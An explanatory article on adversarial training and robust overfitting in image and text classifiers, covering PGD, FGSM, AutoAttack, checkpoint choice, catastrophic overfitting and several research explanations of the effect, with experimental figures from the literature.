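# Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint in adversarial training

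## Adversarial training and how a model is scored

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to give the same answer when an input is changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image in the way that most increases the current network's error, and the network learns from the altered images. The method works within limits, but past a certain point, further training often makes the network less robust on new images, while its accuracy on unaltered images holds or improves. Researchers call this loss of robustness robust overfitting, and ordinary training mostly lacks a similar problem. The most robust saved version of the network and the most accurate one can therefore come from different moments of the same run, so someone has to choose which to use.

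### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model errs on it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then worked out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), and shifted each value by 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the changed picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

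"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains why small perturbations can have large effects using a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This change can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because an image has thousands of inputs, and neural networks behave linearly enough for the small changes to add up in the same way. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel.

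A claim that a model is robust has meaning only under a specified threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make to the input. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, consists of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The usual threat model for it lets the attacker change every number by up to 8/255, which is eight levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale that image files use. The change $\delta$ must therefore satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, where the L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. A common alternative limits the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, often to 128/255, which lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

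### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a finite set of training images it reads

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

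Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to $x_i$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum were small enough for every training image, no permitted change to any of them could cause an error.

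Computing that maximum exactly is out of reach for networks of any size, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change inside the permitted region and repeats one step:

$$\tilde\delta = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y)\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde\delta,\, \epsilon),\, -\epsilon\big)$$

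For example, say the step size $\alpha$ is 2/255 and earlier steps have already raised a pixel value by 7/255. If the gradient is positive, raising the value further would increase the loss, so the step adds 2/255 and brings the total change to 9/255. The projection (the max and min on the right) then cuts the change back to the limit of 8/255. If the gradient is negative, the change drops to 5/255, which is within the limit. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value with a weak influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence. Implementations also clip the result to keep every pixel between black and full intensity.

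The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example, is related to this procedure but takes only one step, of size $\epsilon$.

Mądry and colleagues tested how closely PGD approximates the worst-case loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that a single run of PGD finds about as high a loss as any other gradient-based search would. There could still be worse points that all such searches miss.

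In the CIFAR-10 set-up from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), each training step draws a batch of 128 images and runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image against the current network. It then computes the average loss on the altered images and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Because the update changes the network slightly, the attack starts afresh on the next batch. Each training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a normal one, since it needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the update.

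Theory only partly justifies this recipe, despite its success. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction in which the outer loss falls, provided the functions are smooth. Real networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily throughout training.

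The min-max objective includes only altered images, which matters a great deal for choosing among saved versions of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean and altered images equal weight in the loss. Under the min-max objective, any accuracy on clean images is a by-product of training on altered ones.

### Error and loss

Clean error is the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies, and robust error is the share it misclassifies when an attack has altered them within the threat model. Accuracy is 100% minus error in both cases. (Papers often write "standard" or "natural" for clean.)

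Each error has a matching loss, nearly always cross-entropy. If the model assigns probability $p_y$ to the correct class, the cross-entropy on that image is $-\log p_y$. With natural logarithms, this is 0.11 when $p_y$ is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.61 when it is 0.01, and it has no upper bound. Clean loss is the average cross-entropy over unaltered images, and robust loss is the average over attacked ones.

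Error and loss usually move together, but not always. This invented example follows three images at three points in a training run. There are two classes, so a prediction is right whenever the correct class gets a probability above 0.5. The first three rows give the probability of the correct class.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Image 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
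| Image 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Error | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average loss | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.61 |

Between the middle and the late version, the error stays the same while the loss more than doubles, entirely because the model goes from mildly to confidently wrong on image 3. Between the early and the late version, the error halves while the loss doubles. This can happen because error depends only on whether each prediction is correct, while loss also depends on confidence. When a network becomes more confident about every image, its loss falls slightly on each one it gets right and rises sharply on each one it gets wrong. Picking the saved version with the lowest loss may therefore give a different result from picking the one with the lowest error, even on the same images.

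### Epochs, checkpoints and held-out data

An epoch is one pass through the training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of them, so an epoch takes 391 steps with batches of 128. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, commonly at the end of each epoch.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Trainers usually start with a high rate and cut it later, which is called learning-rate decay. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting. After a cut, the weights come to fit the training images much more closely. The scores can change abruptly within a few epochs, so they are worth watching just after a cut.

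A fair score depends on keeping three sets of images separate. The trainer computes gradients on the training set and uses a held-out validation set for decisions such as which checkpoint to keep. The test set should be used only for the final score, because a checkpoint picked for its test score will tend to do better on those images than on new ones. CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, so researchers hold out some of the training images; Rice and colleagues held out 1,000.

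### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image. Measuring robust accuracy requires searching for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image, and the search can miss one that exists. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and threat model, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

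Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that running PGD for more steps does not fix the problem. They traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point however long it runs. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing such a network's raw outputs by a constant changes none of its predictions, but on one published defence it restored the gradients and sharply lowered the measured robustness. The defence had looked stronger than it was because of the scale of its outputs.

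Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves the user nothing to tune:

- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls
- APGD on a different loss, which is immune to the rescaling problem, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all and queries the model up to 5,000 times

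A model withstands the set on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The clearest example of why the attacks need to vary is a network that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted APGD. Adversarially trained models did much better. A CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 85.34%, had a reported robust accuracy of 58% and scored 53.42% against the set.

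A stronger attack lowers some models' scores more than others, so the choice of attack can change which model looks best. In the same tests, a model with a reported score of 55.0% dropped to 43.48%, below another that went from 53.29% to 49.25%. The two models were trained with different methods. Checkpoints from a single run are presumably much more alike, but their order can in principle change too.

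AutoAttack is still the usual final test of a model's robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. Croce and Hein claimed only that it should be the minimum test for a new defence. Its settings also affect the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a lighter version, with 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images, gave accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

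Researchers rarely use AutoAttack during training because it takes so much computation. An image that survives every attack takes about 1,900 gradient steps plus the 5,000 queries, compared with ten steps for the PGD attack in Rice and colleagues' training runs. So researchers tend to monitor a run with PGD and save AutoAttack for the end, which means the attack that guides their choice of checkpoint is weaker than the one used to score it. For instance, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten-step PGD to compare training and test robustness and AutoAttack to estimate the worst case.

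A 200-epoch training run can produce 200 checkpoints, each with a clean score and a robust score. Developers normally release only one, and they choose it in different ways. As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, kept the checkpoint with the best clean validation accuracy, for adversarially trained models as well. These methods select different models when the two scores peak at different epochs.

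## Robust overfitting

In deep learning, clean test error usually keeps falling slowly or levels off as training continues, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so developers run the whole schedule and keep the last checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that doing this in adversarial training makes the final network less robust. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust test error rose from 43.2% shortly after epoch 100 to 51.4% at the end of training, at epoch 200.

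### Definition

Robust overfitting is a rise in robust test error with further training while robust training error keeps falling. Let $R_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $R_{\text{test}}(t)$ be the robust errors after epoch $t$, let $T$ be the last epoch, and let $t^*$ be the epoch with the lowest robust test error. A run shows robust overfitting when

$$R_{\text{test}}(T) > R_{\text{test}}(t^*) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{train}}(T) < R_{\text{train}}(t^*)$$

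The size of the effect is $R_{\text{test}}(T) - R_{\text{test}}(t^*)$. This comparison means little unless the threat model and the attack stay the same throughout.

Robust overfitting starts when test robustness begins to get worse. A gap between training and test robustness does not by itself count as robust overfitting, because nearly every network does better on the images it trained on, and that gap can widen while test robustness is still improving.

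Rice and colleagues define robust overfitting in terms of loss, but they report most of their results as error rates, and the two do not always change in the same direction.

*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) uses a similar term, "robust generalization overfitting", with a different meaning. It refers to vision-language models resisting attacks better on the classes used for tuning than on new ones. This gap between classes need not involve any decline over time.

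### The CIFAR-10 run

Rice and colleagues set out to repeat Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They used a Wide ResNet that was 28 layers deep and ten times the basic width. A Wide ResNet is a standard image network with shortcut connections between layers.

The first 100 epochs look like normal training. At the first cut in the learning rate, robust test error falls sharply to its minimum of 43.2%. It then rises for most of the remaining run, while robust training error keeps falling. A developer can therefore see the problem only by attacking images that the network has not trained on.

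Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained networks with standard PGD and still saw the effect. Robust test accuracy peaked partway through training, then declined as robust training accuracy rose.

### Other datasets and training methods

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three more datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of everyday photographs. They used an 18-layer ResNet for most of these runs and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. The errors below are percentages of test images, and the last column is in percentage points.

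| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 ± 0.40 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | L2 | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 ± 0.27 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 ± 0.41 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 ± 0.46 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 ± 0.39 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 ± 0.09 | 5.7 |
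| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 ± 8.87 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | L2 | reported inconsistently | 63.0 | 94.8 ± 1.16 | 31.8 |

The two error columns are not quite comparable. "Final" is the average over the last five epochs, with its standard deviation, while "best" is the lowest test error of the whole run. Test error varies from epoch to epoch, so the minimum is partly luck, and the rise is slightly overstated in every row. For CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, the variation at the end is about 0.4 points, so luck might account for a point or so of the 8.2-point rise. It could account for a good part of the 1.2-point rise in the L2 run on SVHN. A separate check on the 18-layer network suggests that the bias is small. The checkpoint that did best on 1,000 validation images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the lowest test error of the run.

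The ImageNet rows need more caution. Rice and colleagues took published robust models and continued training them at a low learning rate, rather than training from scratch. The L-infinity model's robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%. The scores were so noisy that Rice and colleagues smoothed the plotted curves over ten epochs. The increase in error is far too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

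Robust overfitting also occurred with other training methods. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust error, robust error on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. With single-step FGSM training, it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. TRADES did not overfit on the 18-layer network with its original schedule, which stops at epoch 100, soon after two learning-rate cuts. Rice and colleagues attributed this to the short schedule and the small network. The same network did overfit with their usual 200-epoch schedule.

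### The learning rate

Because the CIFAR-10 curve turns just after a cut in the learning rate, the sudden cut was an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on the 18-layer network:

- a staircase that lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs
- a straight line from 0.1 down to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs
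- a cycle that climbs to 0.2 and then returns to zero over 200 epochs

The gentler schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred and the best checkpoints were worse. A sudden cut in the learning rate lowers robust error quickly, leaving a short window before overfitting undoes the gain. A gradual reduction spreads the improvement over many epochs, and overfitting presumably sets in before the improvement is complete.

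Changing the timing or size of the sudden learning rate cut affected the best robust error, but overfitting still followed in all of these runs. Cutting the rate at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave best robust errors between 46.9% and 47.4%, compared with 46.7% for a cut at epoch 100. Cutting it to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best error to 46.0%, while cutting it only to 0.05 gave 49.3%.

On SVHN, robust overfitting began before the first learning rate cut, so a cut is not necessary for it. In the L2 run, robust test error was already rising after epoch 9. The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting starts once the rate is below some threshold, and that SVHN training began below it. Their ImageNet runs are consistent with this. The L2 model barely changed until they lowered the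 rate to 0.001, while the L-infinity model, which had already trained at 0.001, got worse without a further cut. However, the threshold would have to differ between datasets, and they did not measure it directly.

Choosing the right training length can also avoid the decline. With FGSM training and a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, the last checkpoint had a robust error of 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint from the 200-epoch run. Fewer epochs left the network undertrained and more led to overfitting again, so choosing the schedule length is a form of early stopping with the stopping time fixed in advance.

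### How it differs from ordinary overfitting

In classical overfitting, a model that fits its training data too closely gets worse on new data of the same kind. Robust overfitting matches that description if "data" means attacked images, but the same network's accuracy on clean images often does not fall. In the CIFAR-10 run, clean test error was slightly lower at the end than at the most robust checkpoint, although it rose on ImageNet and in one of the CIFAR-100 runs. A developer who watches only clean accuracy can therefore train past the most robust checkpoint without noticing.

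### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step FGSM training, which replaces the ten PGD steps with one and so needs far less computation, can fail in another, much more abrupt way. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that the network can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks, which they called catastrophic overfitting. One of their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

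Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked such a collapse on CIFAR-10 test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by its FGSM accuracy would therefore have picked a network with no real robustness.

The collapse comes from FGSM's reliance on a single gradient, taken at the original image. If the loss is linear within the permitted region, the gradient is the same everywhere and one full-sized step finds the worst permitted change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly linear the loss was by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point $x+\eta$:

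$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\right]$$

The measure is 1 when the loss is linear in the region and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. Before the collapse, the single step of FGSM did nearly as well as PGD: the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above that under FGSM. At the collapse, the measure dropped sharply. The network had become so nonlinear around each image that a single step no longer produced a damaging change. From then on, FGSM produced easy training examples, and training on them did not push the network to become robust to anything else.

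Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point inside the permitted region raised PGD accuracy from 0% to 44.01%. They thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to changes at the corners of the region, which removes most of that variety. Robust accuracy hardly changed (50.64% against 50.48%). They argue that the random start instead works by making the average change shorter, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. In support, they ran FGSM without a random start, using a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. With early stopping it scored 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

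In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the random start prevented the collapse up to a radius of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss to keep gradients at neighbouring inputs aligned, and it prevented the collapse at larger radii.

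A developer can detect catastrophic overfitting fairly easily by attacking one training batch with PGD and checking whether accuracy has dropped to zero. It can also be reversed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) restored robustness after each collapse by switching to PGD for a few batches. Robust overfitting, by contrast, develops under the same attack that training uses, and it can't be detected from the training images.

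Rice and colleagues separated robust overfitting from collapse in FGSM training. With a random start and a step size of 10/255, a long run eventually collapsed. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust test error still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8%, as reported above. A stronger training attack would not have prevented this rise, since networks trained with ten-step PGD overfit in the same way.

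The two failures may still be related. Lin (2025) argues in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve networks memorising particular training patterns too strongly. Even if that is right, developers need different checks to catch the two failures.

### Double descent

Robust overfitting also seems to conflict with double descent, the well-known finding that test error often falls, rises for a while, and then falls again as a network grows. Double descent helps to explain why very large networks work well despite having enough capacity to memorise their training data. Longer training also lets a network fit its data more closely, so one might expect robust test error to fall again if training continued.

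Rice and colleagues tested the effect of size by training 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10. Robust test error did follow a double descent as width increased. At every width, however, the last checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one. The two largest widths for which they give figures were:

| Width factor | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
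| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the network's width lowered robust error at both the best and final checkpoints and narrowed the gap between them from 8.2 points to 7.0. Choosing the right epoch still helped more. The wider network had roughly four times as many weights, but its robust error at the end of training was 5.6 points higher than the narrower network's at its best checkpoint. Size and training time evidently affect robustness differently, even though both help a network fit its training data.

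### Text classifiers

Robust overfitting also occurs with text. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) studied BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, while training it further to classify short passages as positive or negative. An attacker cannot change a word by 8/255 as they can a pixel value, so the PGD attack changes the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

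They trained for up to 100 epochs with three adversarial training methods, each using ten attack steps. Robust training loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs. Robust test loss began rising early in training and kept rising, without the late dip seen on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint judged by loss would be one of the very first. They saw similar behaviour with other datasets and with DeBERTa, a later model of the same family.

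To see what the model had learned, Zhu and Rao attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points. The model still classified most of them correctly. When the attack took more than the ten steps used in training, the model's loss rose sharply and its accuracy fell, even on sentences it had trained on. They concluded that the model had memorised its adversarial training data.

Zhu and Rao's evidence is weaker than the image results in one respect, because their main curve tracks loss rather than error. Some of the rise may come from the model growing more confident in mistakes it already made. Real attacks on text also usually swap words, and PGD robustness carried over poorly to those attacks. Under TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, the three adversarially trained BERT models kept between 6% and 15% accuracy on the sentiment task, compared with 7% for a model without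 adversarial training. Zhu and Rao did not track robustness to word swaps during training, so whether it also peaks early is an open question.

### Pretrained vision transformers

Some recent work describes settings where robust overfitting is weak or absent. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started with a Swin transformer, an attention-based image model, that had already been adversarially trained on another dataset. They adapted it to Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, for 40 epochs.

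Training only the final classification layer kept clean and robust accuracy steady through all 40 epochs, even with single-step FGSM and radii up to 32/255. Training every weight with FGSM was also stable at 8/255, the radius at which a 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch lost nearly all its robustness. It became unstable at larger radii, with catastrophic overfitting at 16/255, where its peak robust accuracy was 10 points below that of PGD training.

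Zhao and Bagchi suspect that training few weights protects the model by limiting how far the pretrained features can change. That seems plausible for the final-layer runs, which had little capacity to memorise anything. Zhao and Bagchi provide less evidence about robust overfitting when all the weights change, because they looked mainly for sudden collapses and, for full training, compared methods by peak robustness, which leaves out whatever happens after the peak.

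There is also a theoretical case that close fitting need not do damage. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches. One carries a signal of strength $\|\mu\|_2$ that reveals the class, and the others contain only random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The attacker may change each patch by up to $\tau$. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training examples and $\tau$ is moderate, training brings the robust training loss close to zero and, with high probability, the robust test error satisfies

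$$R_{\text{test}} \le \exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|_2-\tau)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right)$$

for some positive constant $C$. (This is their bound with the definition of the signal-to-noise ratio written out.) The numerator measures how much signal is left after the attacker has removed as much as possible. An attack half as strong as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter of its clean value, and the guarantee disappears as $\tau$ approaches the full signal strength.

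A network can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data if the signal clearly outweighs both the noise and the attack. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets agreed with the conditions they derived. But every example in their artificial data has an equally clear signal, while real photographs vary a great deal in how hard they are to classify. Robust overfitting also occurs in practical transformers. Zhang and colleagues cite SAFER, a 2025 method by Gopal and colleagues that fine-tunes selected layers of vision transformers to reduce it.

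## Explanations of robust overfitting

An explanation of robust overfitting has to account for several facts besides the decline in robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the decline starts soon after a cut in the learning rate, it barely occurs when the attacker's radius is small, and clean accuracy mostly doesn't decline with it. Researchers have attributed robust overfitting to the memorisation of particular images, an imbalance between the training and attack algorithms, the shape of the loss around the final weights, and the mathematics of worst-case losses. Several of them also derived a remedy, and whether it works helps test their explanation.

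### Memorising hard images

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to "one-hot" labels, the normal training labels that give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack pushes them closer. The network should have low confidence on these images, but training on one-hot labels pushes it towards full confidence. Early in training, the network fits the easy images, while its loss on the hard ones stays high. Later it memorises the hard ones too, and Dong and colleagues argue that this memorisation lowers robustness on new images. In their view, the labels suit the clean images and become misleading only for the attacked versions.

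They first trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels to check whether a network can memorise attacked images. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which is possible only through memorisation. Standard PGD training failed to converge because its gradients were unstable, but it converged when they started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the robust loss.

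Two observations connect memorisation with robust overfitting. First, robust overfitting did not occur at small radii, where the attacker can barely change an image and a confident label is still reasonable. Second, the training images had a similar order of robust loss in two networks with different random starting weights, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the images. But this agreement does not show that fitting the hard images does harm.

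The remedy tests the idea more directly. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average $\hat p_i$ of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta) - \hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden rise in confidence. Dong and colleagues compared this penalty with other methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet and a radius of 8/255. The figures are percentage accuracies under AutoAttack.

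| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Most of the drop in robust test accuracy remained with label smoothing, which makes every label less certain by the same amount. The drop nearly disappeared with temporal ensembling, which softens the target most for images the network is unsure about. This fits the claim that hard images cause robust overfitting. However, the temporal ensembling penalty also slows changes in the network's predictions on every other image, so the result does not isolate the effect of hard images.

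### Fitting images that have become easy

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and dropped the images whose robust loss fell in a chosen range. Robust overfitting still occurred when they dropped high-loss images at about epoch 100, just before robust test accuracy usually declines, but it disappeared when they dropped low-loss images from the start.

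Some of those images had a low loss before the learning-rate cut, while others reached it only afterwards. Yu and colleagues tested the two groups separately and found that the newly low-loss images caused most of the robust overfitting. They suggest that the attacks on these images become too weak as the network grows more robust, so it no longer learns anything useful from them.

Simply deleting the images would leave less training data, so their remedy, minimum-loss-constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps every image and intervenes when its loss falls below a threshold. One version multiplies the loss back up to the threshold. Another shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss on the low-loss images before it computes the update. The results on CIFAR-10, again in per cent, were:

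| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling appears to eliminate robust overfitting under PGD, but under AutoAttack the network's best checkpoint is about 20 points less robust than that of a network from standard training. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to the scale of the network's outputs, which also made an earlier defence look stronger than it was. Only the weight-perturbation version counts as support for their explanation. They also reversed both interventions to lower the loss on the low-loss images, and found that robust overfitting continued and robustness got worse.

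"Low loss" is defined broadly here. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a 22% probability for the correct class, so the remedy also acts on many attacked images that the network may still get wrong. The CIFAR-100 threshold of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for a uniform guess. Raising the CIFAR-10 threshold further kept narrowing the gap between the best and last checkpoints, but it lowered robustness and eventually made training collapse.

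Yu and colleagues say their result contradicts that of Dong and colleagues, who attributed robust overfitting to high-loss images. The two groups may partly be describing the same images at different times. An image that is hard at epoch 90 but memorised by epoch 150 goes from a high loss to a low one, and images whose loss had newly become low caused most of the robust overfitting in Yu and colleagues' test.

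The studies conflict over what happens when hard images are removed. Yu and colleagues dropped high-loss images and still saw overfitting. Dong and colleagues tested co-teaching, which trains two networks, each filtering out images that look mislabelled (normally those with a high loss) before the other trains on them. This cut the drop from 5.90 points to 1.11. Co-teaching also differs from Yu and colleagues' procedure in using two networks and revising its selection during training, so the results do not settle which images matter.

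### An imbalance between trainer and attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which changes the weights to lower the loss, and an attacker, which changes the images to raise it. In their CIFAR-10 runs, robust test accuracy levelled off and stayed level while the learning rate was high. Whenever they cut the rate, early or late, robust overfitting followed immediately. They argue that smaller steps let the trainer draw intricate decision boundaries around individual training images, until the attacker can no longer fool the network on them.

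Wang and colleagues explain why this harms robustness on new images in terms of non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class of a clean image but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose that the attacker adds a non-robust "dog" pattern to a training photograph of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. At a high learning rate, the network cannot learn to correct this mistake. After the learning rate is cut, it memorises the label "cat" for this image and also learns to associate the dog pattern with cats. An attacker can then add more of the dog pattern to a new photograph of a dog and make the network classify it as a cat. Before the cut, the attacker would have needed patterns from another class, which are harder to find when starting from a photograph of a dog.

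Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this account:

- They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and gave them to later versions of the network. Without a learning-rate cut, later versions classified fewer than 25% correctly. With a cut, they classified most of them correctly.
- If attacks often turned training cats into dogs before the cut, attacks on test images should increasingly turn dogs into cats afterwards. This correlation rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.
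- Attacked test images contained less and less of the class to which the network wrongly assigned them, as one would expect if the attacker no longer needed patterns from that class.

The reversed confusion between classes is the most informative result, because we would have no reason to expect it if the network were merely memorising its training data.

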